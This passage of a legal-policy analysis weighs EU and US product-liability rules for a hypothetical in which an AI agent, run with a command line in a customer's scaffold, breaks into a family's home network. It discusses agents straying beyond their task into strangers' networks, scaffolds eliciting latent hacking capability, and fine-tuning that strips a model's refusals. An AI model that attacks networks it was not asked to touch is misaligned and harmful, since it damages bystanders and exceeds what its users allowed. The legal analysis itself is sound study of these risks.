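
### The time of sale in American law

In American products liability, the defect must exist when the defendant sells or distributes the product. Ramakrishnan quotes the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, under which a commercial seller who "sells or distributes a defective product" is liable for harm the defect causes. Under this rule, a danger that somebody else adds later is not the seller's defect. The family would rely on the parameters answer to show that the danger existed in January 2027, or on the safeguard answer to show that the protection was missing then.

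Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, if the claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers, among other things, whether a safer alternative design was feasible "at the time of manufacture". A refusal method invented in June 2027 would therefore not count as an alternative for a model finished in January 2027. The instruction has no equivalent of the EU's later date for products that remain under the manufacturer's control.

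The meaning of "time of sale" is unclear for a hosted model. Ramakrishnan describes hosted release as continuous deployment, with updates at various points. A court might use the date the model first went on sale, the date of its last update or the date the customer gained access. A claimant would usually prefer the latest of these, because more was feasible by then.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects to the word "design". People write the instructions in conventional software, but developers find a model's parameters through training rather than designing them. Developers do design some parts of an AI product, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. But suppose the system prompt was faultless, and the complaint is that the developer tested too little and so released a model with a latent propensity to do harm. Asking a jury about the cost of "an alternative design"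 would then be confusing, or at best an indirect way of asking how much testing the developer should have done, which a court could ask directly under negligence law.

Catherine Sharkey, a leading supporter of products liability for AI, has argued that the developer's choices, including how to clean the training data and test the model, can support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks that focusing on the finished product distorts the significance of those choices. The objection seems weaker if the complaint is about a missing refusal, because developers train refusals deliberately and a jury can understand an alternative design that is the same model with one more refusal. The objection is stronger if nobody had thought of the danger, because then there was no particular refusal to add.

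The safeguard answer is harder to apply in American law because some safeguards are not part of the product. If an employee overlooks signs of misuse in a hosted model's records, that doesn't make the model's design worse. Ramakrishnan therefore sees no plausible product liability claim in that case, although a negligence claim remains possible. The family also couldn't easily argue that the model was too dangerous to sell in any form, because courts generally accept that argument only for products of very low social value.

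A person injured by a weapon that a third party had made from fertiliser sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. In 1998, a US federal appeals court rejected the claim because the claimant couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan argues that the court should have considered the injured person's expectations, not the customer's. If a court applied the 1998 court's reasoning to AI, the producer could argue that its model was as safe as a programmer would expect. That argument should carry less weight under EU law, which refers to the expectations of the public at large.

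### Rerunning the base model

Both legal systems need a way to separate what the model did from what others added. Hacker and Holweg propose rerunning the unmodified base model to see whether it produces the same harmful output. If it does not do so at a statistically significant rate, the modification caused the harm and only the customiser is liable. If it does, the original producer is liable. If both contributed, for instance because the customiser made an existing risk worse, both may be liable for the whole loss. The Directive does not include this test, but a producer could use such a result to support its defence under Article 11(1)(c).

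The experiment works best for fine-tuning. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company turns a general model into a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates. The tester can run the same applications through the original and modified models, using the same software for both. If only the modified model discriminates, the fault must be in the company's training data.

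A scaffold can't be isolated in the same way, because it is both the modification and the means of drawing out what the model can do. Removing it takes away both, while leaving it in place means testing the customer's modified system. The tester has to choose a set-up in between, and that choice can decide the case.

Suppose an expert runs the unmodified January model 100 times in each of four set-ups, against a copy of the family's network. Testing for statistical significance requires a rate to compare against, so suppose also that the court treats a 1% success rate as negligible. Four or more successes in 100 runs would then be significant at the usual 5% level, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed that often less than 2% of the time.

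| Set-up | Successful break-ins in 100 runs | Significantly above 1%? | Apparent source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written reply, no tools | 0 | No | Customer's program |
| Command line, 2 million tokens | 1 | No | Customer's program |
| Command line, 50 million tokens | 9 | Yes | Base model |
| Customer's program, 50 million tokens | 40 | Yes | Base model |

The parameters are identical in every row. The tester changed only the token budget between the second and third rows, and liability moved from the customer to the producer. The producer could point to the rise from 9 to 40 and argue that the customer's program made matters worse, and Hacker and Holweg might then hold both liable.

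The result also depends on the number of runs. If a model's true success rate is 2% and the test compares it with a rate of 1%, 100 runs will produce about two successes, which is not significantly more than the one expected. In 2,000 runs, the same model would succeed about 40 times instead of the expected 20, and the difference would be clearly significant. A party that wants to blame the customer's program therefore has a reason to pay for only a small test.

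Hacker and Holweg refer to "standard test conditions" for the base model and recommend that its producer test it in a generic environment with standard benchmarks. Although this may be suitable for a biased insurance chatbot, it would systematically favour the producer in a case about a latent capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, refused questions about biological threats that a fine-tuned copy answered well. Retesting the release version would have suggested that the fine-tuning created the whole capability, although much of the knowledge was probably already in the parameters. That result is hard to defend if the question is where the capability came from, but it is defensible if the defect is a missing safeguard, since the release version had one and somebody removed it.

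The Directive requires courts to consider the other products that people can be expected to use with the model. This suggests a better set-up for the rerun, in which the tester could give the base model the tools, scaffold and token budget that an ordinary customer could be expected to use. For the January model, these would probably include a command line and a long run, but not necessarily every feature of the customer's program. What could be expected also depends on what people knew at the time. The court should fix the set-up and the number of runs before anyone sees a result, or each side will present the row of the table that suits it.

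None of this is possible unless someone has kept the January version. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified models, each of which would take up gigabytes to terabytes. They also want courts to presume fault or a defect if the producer has not registered a reference copy, but they acknowledge that this would need new legislation. Under the existing Directive, a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, but the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A producer that deleted the January version before anyone sued might therefore avoid the presumption, but it would also have destroyed the best evidence for a defence it has to prove.

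## Whether anyone could have discovered the capability at release

Even if the court finds that the model was already defective when the producer released it in January 2027, the producer can still argue that nobody could have known about the defect then. EU law allows this argument as the development-risk defence, but the producer must prove it. American courts consider a similar question when deciding whether there was a defect at all, and the injured person usually has the burden of proof.

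### What the producer has to prove

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 Directive, a producer is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not make it possible to discover the defect. The producer therefore has to show that no test would have found the defect, and the family doesn't have to name one that would have. The producer's own clean test results can't prove this alone, because they cover only the set-ups it chose to test.

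The objective standard goes back to a dispute over the 1985 Directive. The test in British law was whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned no-fault liability into liability for negligence, since a company could escape by taking its industry's standard precautions. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). It found no clear conflict with the Directive, partly because the Commission could not point to any British ruling that had misapplied it.

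The judges nevertheless tied the defence to the most advanced knowledge in any field, regardless of an industry's usual practice. The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge. If actual knowledge were the test, a company that never looked for dangers would have the best defence. An AI company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it tested as much as its competitors did, or that it overlooked a technique security researchers had published.

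The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. The European Court of Justice acknowledged that this condition is hard to interpret and left it to national courts. A scaffold in a public code repository seems clearly accessible, while a method that a rival laboratory keeps secret probably isn't. Techniques that circulate in a private hackers' forum fall somewhere in between. If the producer's own staff had found the danger, the producer could hardly argue that the knowledge was inaccessible.

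The Directive does not remove the development-risk defence for AI systems, since Article 11(1)(e) makes no exception for them. Article 11(2) withdraws only the defence that the defect arose after release, and it does so when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' critical commentary, *Product Liability Directive*, confirms that the development-risk defence remains.

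### How control moves the date

Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Kennedys' *A new liability framework for products and AI*, a law firm's summary, mentions only the date the product reached the market. The omission matters more for a hosted model than for a kettle, because the model's producer may keep control of it for years.

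A producer could read the word "or" as a choice and ask the court to consider only January 2027. But the recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect during that period. This seems the better reading, because a producer that can still change its model can also act on what people learn about it. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

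On that reading, a scaffold published in June 2027 counts against a hosted model that does harm in January 2028. The Directive sets no grace period for retesting. If a method appeared on Monday and a customer used it on Tuesday, the producer would apparently lose the defence, although no producer could have retested its model overnight. A court might soften this result by asking when the method became accessible in practice. The producer of a hosted model can still use the defence if nobody could have found the danger before the harm occurred.

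For a downloaded model, the relevant date is probably January 2027, though that depends on the unsettled question of whether publishing a new version counts as supplying an update. A claimant could also argue that the producer still has control of the model after release. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it "authorises or consents to" another person's modification of the product, and many open-weight licences expressly allow anyone to modify the model. The producer would answer that it can't control copies whose owners it doesn't know, and could add that, according to the European Union, a product normally leaves the manufacturer's control when it reaches the market. The producer's answer seems more sensible, though the definition gives the claimant some support.

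The rules therefore treat a producer that can monitor and repair its model more strictly than one that gives up that ability. This is fair to the extent that only the first producer can respond to new knowledge, but it also gives cautious producers a legal reason to prefer open release. Models released before 9 December 2026 don't raise this problem in the same way, because the 1985 Directive refers only to knowledge at the time the producer put the product into circulation.

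### Four ways to miss a capability

The family's case is easiest if the customer's program ran the model in an ordinary loop with a command line, which METR's guidelines had included since 2024, and the producer never tried it. The method was public, and under an objective standard it doesn't matter that the producer didn't use it. The producer's best reply is that if the model rarely succeeds, a competent tester could have tried the method and seen nothing. The producer could add that there were a great many published prompts and scaffolds to choose from. But these arguments are about whether the producer took reasonable care, and the defence in Article 11(1)(e) depends on whether discovery was possible, so it should fail.

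The case is harder to decide if the method was public but expensive. A test thorough enough to rule out a rare success might cost $30,000 for one set-up, or $31 million for a thousand. The family would point out that the article doesn't mention cost, and that a cost limit would reintroduce negligence. The producer would reply that the article concerns the state of knowledge, and that a result nobody could get without $31 million of experiments was not part of that knowledge. If every conceivable experiment counted, hardly any defect would be undiscoverable and the defence would be useless. This reply has some force at $31 million but very little at $30,000, particularly if the customer needed only a few runs.

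The defence fits best when somebody invents the method after release. If the customer downloaded the model and used a scaffold based on an idea from June 2027, the producer can argue that nobody knew of the idea in January. The family's best answer is that the producer must show that no method could have revealed the defect, not just the customer's scaffold. Fine-tuning on a few worked examples, for example, might have shown in January that the model could already attack networks.

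An expert could test this answer by rerunning the January model with only the methods that were public in January 2027. If the model broke into the test network in 9 of 100 runs, the novelty of the June scaffold would be irrelevant. If it failed in thousands of varied runs, the producer would have good evidence for its defence. If the producer hosted the model, the expert should also test it with methods published later in 2027, while the producer still had control.

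The producer's position is strongest if the capability needed a tool or data that did not yet exist. Suppose the customer's agent relied on a list of software flaws that a government compiled in secret and somebody leaked in autumn 2027. Nobody outside that government could have tested the model with the list in January. The family could answer that testers can imitate missing data by planting flaws in a simulated network, giving the model a list of them, and seeing whether it attacks a network its user doesn't own. If it did, testers could have discovered the capability at release, even though they couldn't have known where a real list would come from.

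That answer works much better for a predictable kind of tool than for one that does something new. If the tool was unpredictable, the family might lose before the court reached the defence. Under Article 7, the court considers the effect of other products only if that effect is reasonably foreseeable, so it might find that the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A hosted model becomes harder to defend once the list has leaked, because the producer can then test the model with it.

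### What exactly must have been discoverable

The result often depends on how broadly a court describes what people could have discovered. On the broadest description, they need only have been able to discover that scaffolds and tools bring out capabilities producers haven't seen. Researchers had known this for years by January 2027; Davidson and colleagues published a survey of such gains in 2023. Rane similarly argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a draft article on AI and the law, that the creators of AI systems know to expect unexpected behaviour, while consumers don't. A company that sells a product knowing it has undiscovered abilities has arguably accepted the risk.

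If this description were right, no producer could use the defence for a latent capability, which is hard to reconcile with a Directive that makes no exception for AI. A producer can also know that models in general surprise people without knowing what is wrong with this one or how to fix it. Doctors know that new medicines can have unexpected side effects, yet the defence is available to drug makers unless national law excludes it.

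On the narrowest description of the defect, the producer has a defence unless someone could have discovered that this model, in this scaffold, could exploit this flaw in the family's router. Almost every new scaffold would then give the producer a defence. The producer could argue that the article refers to "the defectiveness", and so to the particular failing that caused the loss. But a defect under the Directive is a lack of safety, which is more general than a sequence of events. A carmaker that fits weak brakes isn't excused just because nobody could have predicted which hill the car would roll down.

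An English ruling on infected blood suggests a description in between. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had contracted hepatitis C from transfusions. Experts knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test for it in a particular bag. The High Court refused the defence under the 1985 Directive because the risk itself was known. By analogy, a producer that knows a kind of harm is possible can't use the defence just because it couldn't predict the specific instance. The analogy isn't exact. The blood suppliers knew what the defect was but couldn't tell which bags had it, whereas all copies of a model are the same and the producer may not know what the defect is. National courts in the EU also don't have to follow an English judgment.

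If the kind of harm is what counts, the producer in the invented case would struggle. By January 2027, the espionage campaign and the Mexican thefts had shown that a model with a command line can help break into networks. The producer could still argue that its model was much weaker than the ones used in those incidents, so they didn't show that its model could do the same. Courts would also have to decide how broadly to define the kind of harm. "Computer misuse" would cover nearly everything an agent might do wrong online, while "intrusion into home networks" might exclude an attack on a hospital.

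The most defensible reading is probably that the defence fails if anyone using accessible knowledge could have discovered, by any method, that this model lacked the expected protection against this kind of harm. In January, a single request could have shown that the model did not refuse to attack a stranger's network. But the lack of a refusal matters only if the model could carry out the attack, so the court would still have to ask whether anyone could have discovered that capability.

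### Whether AI producers should have this defence

Izquierdo Grau argues in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that the defence should be abolished for products that incorporate AI, or interpreted very restrictively. He would keep it for medicines and food. He traces the defence to the debate that followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. A 1976 draft of the 1985 Directive would have made producers liable even for defects that nobody could detect. The European Parliament proposed an exemption in 1979, and the final Directive included one but let member states exclude it.

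He mainly argues that some unpredictability is inherent in AI, so a producer can't call it an unknown risk. He adds that producers can update digital products after sale, that researchers can now find and translate scientific work more easily, and that EU cybersecurity rules give producers a shared database of vulnerabilities. He finds it difficult to imagine a vulnerability that nobody could have detected or foreseen.

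These arguments fit some AI products better than others. Izquierdo Grau develops the first one mainly through self-driving cars that learn from a whole fleet's data, which are very different from a fixed model running in someone else's scaffold. For a latent capability, the argument also relies on the broadest description of what was discoverable. His point about vulnerabilities concerns attacks on a product, not attacks by a product like the one the family suffered. The argument from updates is stronger, but it doesn't apply to downloaded models. He was writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal and concluded that a producer apparently can't use the defence while it controls the product. Under the adopted text, control lengthens the period but doesn't remove the defence.

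The best case for keeping the defence is that liability for an undiscoverable danger can't make a product safer, because a producer can't design against something that nobody knows how to find. Insurers can't easily price such a danger either. Liability for it might instead discourage producers from releasing models that mostly benefit other people. Izquierdo Grau acknowledges that most respondents to the Commission's consultation opposed deleting the defence. Since the defence rarely applies, keeping it should also leave few victims without compensation.

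However, the family can't guard against an unknown danger either, and it is less able to bear the loss than a company that can spread it over millions of customers. The case for the defence seems strongest for a downloaded model combined with a tool that did not exist at release, and is weakest for a hosted model whose producer could have retested it every month.

The final Directive keeps the defence but lets member states restrict it. Under Article 18, a state can keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. According to Izquierdo Grau, Spain already excludes the defence for medicines and food, and France and Germany do so for blood or pharmaceutical products. A state could introduce a new exclusion for general-purpose AI if it limited the measure to a specific category of products, justified it in the public interest and kept it proportionate. It would have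 to notify the Commission and then hold the measure back for six months, unless the Commission gave its non-binding opinion sooner.

### Foreseeable risk in American law

In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability has no separate defence of this kind, but it makes foreseeability part of the definition of a defect. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. Section 2(c) applies the same idea to instructions and warnings. The official commentary puts the burden on the claimant to show that manufacturers in the field knew or should have known of the risk. Some state courts depart from the Restatement, as they are free to do.

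According to the commentary, if a use is foreseeable, its physical risks usually are too. The commentary treats drugs and toxic chemicals differently because their ordinary use can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. A producer would compare its model to a drug. The family would reply that people plainly expected customers to connect models to command lines, and that attacks were a known result.

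A company can't avoid liability by refusing to test, because under the commentary a seller is presumed to know whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Since the testing only has to be reasonable, the producer can argue that a test was too expensive, which an EU court might ignore. A jury could easily decide that a producer should have spent $30,000 on testing for network attacks, but it could hardly decide that the producer should have spent $31 million.

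The claimant must also show that the missing test would have made a difference. Suppose the January model breaks in once in 1,000 runs. A test of 500 runs would have had a 39% chance of seeing at least one success, and a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 63% chance. If the producer, having seen a success, had a 75% chance of adding a safeguard that stopped this customer, the longer test would have had a 47% chance of preventing the harm. That is still below the usual standard of more likely than not. Juries rarely multiply probabilities like this, but a defendant's expert might present the calculation to them.

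New knowledge after release can create a separate duty to warn. Section 10 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn after sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. This duty applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the burden of warning. The seller must also be able to identify the people who need the warning and reach them in a way that lets them act, and those people must be probably unaware of the risk. According to the commentary, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most sellers, but a seller may have to investigate if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious risk.

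The producer of a hosted model has its customers' account details and sees their requests, so it would often meet these conditions after a dangerous scaffold became public. The producer of a downloaded model may know few of its users and could do little more than publish a notice. Either way, a warning would help only some victims. A customer checking the security of their own network might restrict the agent after reading that it sometimes enters neighbouring networks. A deliberate attacker would ignore the warning or find it useful. EU law gives warnings less weight, since the recitals say that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

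### Whether the law rewards not looking

Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. Rane similarly argues, in discussing foreseeability, that the people best placed to discover harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. An objective test of knowledge should help, because a producer cannot use its own ignorance as a defence. How much it helps depends on how often victims win.

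Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a capability that would cause €50 million of harm. A €1 million test would certainly reveal it, and a €2 million safeguard would then prevent the harm. The expected cost of testing is €1.2 million, which is the price of the test plus a 10% chance of paying for the safeguard. If only actual knowledge counted, a producer that didn't test would pay nothing. Under an objective standard, it should expect to pay €5 million in damages if every victim recovers in full, so testing is cheaper. But if successful claims cover only a fifth of the harm, the expected damages fall to €1 million, and the producer saves money by not testing. A low recovery rate is plausible, because victims may not be able to trace an attack to a model and the Directive excludes many kinds of loss.

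The objective test also does little to encourage research into new testing methods. A producer that invents a better way to draw out dangerous capabilities, and publishes it, adds to the accessible knowledge that courts will use against it in cases about its hosted models. If nobody does the research, the defence stays available to the whole industry. Abolishing the defence would remove this disincentive, because the producer would be liable for a defect whether or not anyone could have found it. This is a better reason for Izquierdo Grau's proposal than the claim that AI is inherently unpredictable.

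Even then, keeping test records would be risky. They can help a claimant prove the defect, and in an American court they may support punitive damages if the company knew of a danger and ignored it. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, and calls for regulation that gives government bodies or independent experts the power to make sure developers investigate.

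Rane would also have courts presume that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people. A company could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of its model's behaviour, or with independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses. Companies would then have a reason to look for dangers and publish what they found.

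## Whether the producer, the integrator or the user answers for the harm

If the court finds that the January model was defective and rejects the producer's defences, the producer must pay, but others may have to pay too. If the court finds for the producer, the family will need to sue someone else. The other possible defendants are the customer who ran the agent, any firm that sold the customer part of it, and anyone who retrained the model. Under EU law, much depends on which of them count as manufacturers. American courts look more at what each party changed and what the others could foresee.

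### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the 2024 Directive, a company that builds an agent around someone else's model and sells it is the manufacturer of that agent, however little it changed the model. The agent is a separate software product, and the model is one of its components. Article 8(1) makes both the integrator and the component's manufacturer liable for damage from a defective component that the integrator built in. A company that only puts its own brand on an unmodified model also counts as a manufacturer.

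Someone who changes the model itself and passes it on may count as its manufacturer. Article 8(2) treats a person as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available on the market or put it into service. Both terms cover only commercial activity, so the rule does not apply to a hobbyist who retrains a model and uses it at home, or to a customer who writes a scaffold to check their own home network.

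A company that writes the same scaffold for its own office faces more risk. European Union law counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and it treats the first use of a new product in the course of business as putting it into service. The company might therefore be liable as the manufacturer of an agent it never sold.

The words "outside the manufacturer's control" also limit Article 8(2). If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the producer's own service, the producer makes the change on its own servers, so the change is probably within its control. The customer may then not be a manufacturer. A company that retrains a downloaded model could similarly argue that a licence authorising modifications keeps the change within the producer's control. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would mean that hardly anyone who retrains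 an open-weight model becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2).

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification. If product safety law sets a threshold for the product, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the level of risk.

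Under the second test, whether a change is a substantial modification can depend on what the producer's risk assessment covered. If the producer's assessment of January 2027 covered hacking through a command line, a firm that adds a command line has not made a substantial modification, because the producer foresaw the change. If the assessment didn't mention hacking, the same addition could be substantial. A less thorough assessment may therefore help the producer by giving it a second defendant to share the cost with, although the producer remains liable for any defect in the model it released.

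It is unclear whether a scaffold modifies a model, since the parameters stay the same. The question matters less than it seems, because a firm that sells a scaffold and a model together is already the manufacturer of the resulting agent, and a firm that sells only the scaffold is the manufacturer of the scaffold.

### A third of the training compute

The AI Act raises a similar question, but for the purpose of deciding who must document and test a modified model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used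 to train the original.

The criterion is that the modification's training compute is more than a third of the original model's training compute, both measured in FLOP (the number of basic arithmetic operations). A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute figure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's summary, gives this figure as 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other models.

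If the January model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^26. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to the survey by Davidson and colleagues, so an ordinary job would use at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. A firm that doesn't know how much compute went into the original would have to use the substitute figure, which lowers the threshold about 30 times, to 3.3 × 10^24. The same job would then come just below it.

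Scaffolds, prompts, tools and longer runs involve no training, so M is zero and they can't cross any threshold of this kind. But changing only the harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's tests, so training compute is a poor guide to how much an addition has changed what people can do with a model.

The Commission chose a fixed threshold partly so that thousands of small firms would know they don't have to take on a model provider's duties. It also expects a modification that meets the threshold to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't binding, and they cover duties under the AI Act, not compensation.

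### Classifying changes by their consequences

Hacker and Holweg keep the compute threshold but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The firm considers who the change might affect and how badly. If the change creates a major new risk, it counts as a substantial modification even if it used very little compute. They point out that training on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and that the compute threshold doesn't apply to prompts, filters or document retrieval (in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt).

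| Change | Training compute | Hacker and Holweg's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and custom assistants | None | Usually insubstantial, unless they introduce a major risk |
| Retrieval from ordinary documents | None | Usually insubstantial |
| Retrieval from highly sensitive documents, such as nuclear safety data | None | Possibly substantial |
| Minor fine-tuning on harmless data | Usually far below a third | Usually insubstantial |
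| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Usually far below a third | Substantial |
| Removing safeguards by changing the parameters | Usually far below a third | Substantial |
| Reinforcement learning with human or AI feedback | Sometimes above a third | Substantial |
| Distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one | Varies | A new model |

Hacker and Holweg's summary has no entry for agent scaffolds. The nearest entry is the custom assistant, which can include a memory and a chain of prompts. By analogy, a scaffold built to break into networks would be a substantial modification, but one for ordinary programming would not. However, they also write that a substantial modification generally requires a change to the model's parameters, and a defendant who wrote a scaffold would rely on that.

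Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act should also become a manufacturer under the 2024 Directive. The Directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of a substantial modification, and they regard the AI Act as the special product safety law for AI. Using one definition for both purposes would be simpler, but the AI Act defines substantial modification only for AI systems, so they have to extend the definition to general-purpose models by analogy. A court that rejected the analogy might turn to the EU's general rules on consumer products, which, according to Hacker and Holweg, don't count changes by the end user, or it might apply the two conditions in Article 4(18) of the Directive.

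The two laws also have different aims. A high threshold makes sense when crossing it brings heavy testing and reporting duties. It makes less sense as a condition for compensating an injured person, because a small amount of harmful training can do as much damage as a large amount. Consequence scanning deals with this problem, but a firm may not know whether it was a manufacturer until a court has examined the consequences.

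### How the liable parties share the cost

If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of them. Suppose the loss is €300,000 and a court considers the integrator 70% responsible and the producer 30%. The injured person can collect all €300,000 from the producer, and Article 14 would then let the producer recover €210,000 from the integrator under national law. If the integrator is bankrupt, the producer bears the integrator's share and the injured person still keeps the full €300,000.

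Article 11(1)(f) gives the producer of the base model a defence in some of these cases. The manufacturer of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product, or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The producer would have a good argument if the integrator had switched off a permission check. The defence is weaker if the model attacked a stranger's network while working in an ordinary loop, because the integrator's design was not unusual. A rerun of the unmodified model would be useful evidence for either side. A firm that substantially modified the model has a similar defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not affect.

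Contracts can move the final cost between companies but can't reduce what the family receives. A producer's terms might require integrators to reimburse it for any damages, subject to national law. The Directive expressly allows an integrator to give up its right to recover from a small software company. This could protect a start-up that sells one part of an agent, though it won't help the largest AI companies.

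Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the producer's liability for a defective product. The producer therefore can't deduct a share for the customer, even if the customer acted recklessly or criminally. But the producer is liable only if the claimant establishes that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage, and the customer's conduct is relevant to both.

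The European Union illustrates the rule with a third party who exploits a security flaw in a product. In the invented case, that example fits the family's router better than the model, which was the means of attack. If the router had a flaw that its maker should have fixed, the family could also sue the router's maker, which could not reduce its liability by blaming the agent. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the family was itself negligent, for example by failing to install the router's updates.

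A manufacturer outside the EU may be difficult to sue, so Article 8 makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable alongside it. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, who would apparently fit the Directive's definition and could be liable for a wiped hard drive. The Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from this requirement, so the family may have nobody in the EU to sue over a downloaded foreign model.

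### The user's own liability

The customer in the invented case is not a manufacturer, so the family would have to sue under national law and would usually have to prove negligence. A customer who deliberately attacked the network would have little defence. One who asked the agent to check their own network might say they had no reason to expect it to leave that network. The family would answer that nobody should give an agent a command line and leave it running overnight without limits. That argument becomes stronger as more reports of straying agents appear.

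National negligence law applies to producers and integrators in addition to the Directive. Hacker and Holweg summarise the duty as doing whatever is possible, reasonable and appropriate, given how much control each party has. They expect courts to use the AI Act's requirements when deciding what care a company owes. In some countries, breaching a statute that protects individuals is itself a ground for a claim.

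Hacker and Holweg's main precedent is a 2013 ruling by Germany's highest civil court on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested defamatory search terms alongside people's names. The court held that Google had to act once it knew about such suggestions, even though software had produced them. By analogy, the producer of a hosted model might have to respond after someone reports that a particular scaffold makes the model attack strangers' networks. The analogy is weaker for a downloaded model, because the producer cannot change a copy on someone else's computer the way Google could change its own search engine.

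### Altered products in American law

*Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), from New York's highest court, is a leading American decision on altered products. Reed-Prentice sold a plastic-moulding machine with a gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moulds. The buyer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a 17-year-old worker put his hand through and was injured. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable, in products liability or negligence, if someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the manufacturer's control and the alteration is the proximate cause of the injury. Reed-Prentice was therefore not liable, even if it could have foreseen the alteration.

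Training the refusals out of a downloaded model looks very much like cutting the hole in the gate in *Robinson*. Writing a scaffold doesn't, because it leaves the safeguards in place, and running the model for longer is even less like an alteration. *Robinson* therefore helps the producer of an open-weight model much more than the producer of a hosted one.

The same court limited the *Robinson* rule in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard. It refused to grant the manufacturer judgment without a trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. A claimant might similarly argue that a producer who released a model with instructions for fine-tuning had designed it to be modified. The producer could reply that it meant people to teach the model medical vocabulary, not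 to remove its refusals. Not all other states follow *Robinson*, and some hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could foresee.

In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), New York's highest court decided that a manufacturer protected by *Robinson* against a design claim may still be liable for failing to warn. A grocery store had removed the guard from a Hobart meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. Hobart had learned that many buyers removed the guards, and its later grinders carried a warning. The court reasoned that a warning costs far less than a machine nobody can tamper with. It added that a manufacturer needn't warn people about obvious dangers or ones they already know about.

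As with warnings after sale, such a claim helps the family only if somebody would have acted on the warning. A company that had removed the model's refusals on purpose already knew what it was doing. The manufacturer's share can also be small. In *Liriano*, the trial jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a partial retrial then put a third of the fault on the injured worker.

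### Models as components

Under American law, a company that sells a sound component for someone else's product usually isn't liable for harm the product causes. A company that sells a general-purpose switch, for example, doesn't have to check the design of every machine that contains one. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the seller of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component, the integration made the finished product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

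AI producers would like courts to treat a base model as a simple component, like a switch. The comparison works if the model merely followed the integrator's faulty instructions. But unlike a switch, a model can select its own actions, and one that enters a neighbour's network without being instructed to is arguably defective itself. A producer whose engineers helped the integrator design its agent would also risk liability for participating in the integration, so giving customers technical help may increase its exposure.

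In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a manufacturer's responsibility for dangerous parts added to its product later. Manufacturers had supplied the Navy with equipment such as pumps and turbines, much of it without the asbestos parts it needed to function. The Navy added the asbestos later, and two veterans exposed to it developed cancer. The manufacturers argued that they were never responsible for parts they hadn't supplied, while the veterans' side wanted a duty to warn whenever the danger was foreseeable.

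The Court rejected both positions. It held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn if its product requires the added part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The Court treated a part as required if the manufacturer told customers to add it, or if the product would be useless without it.

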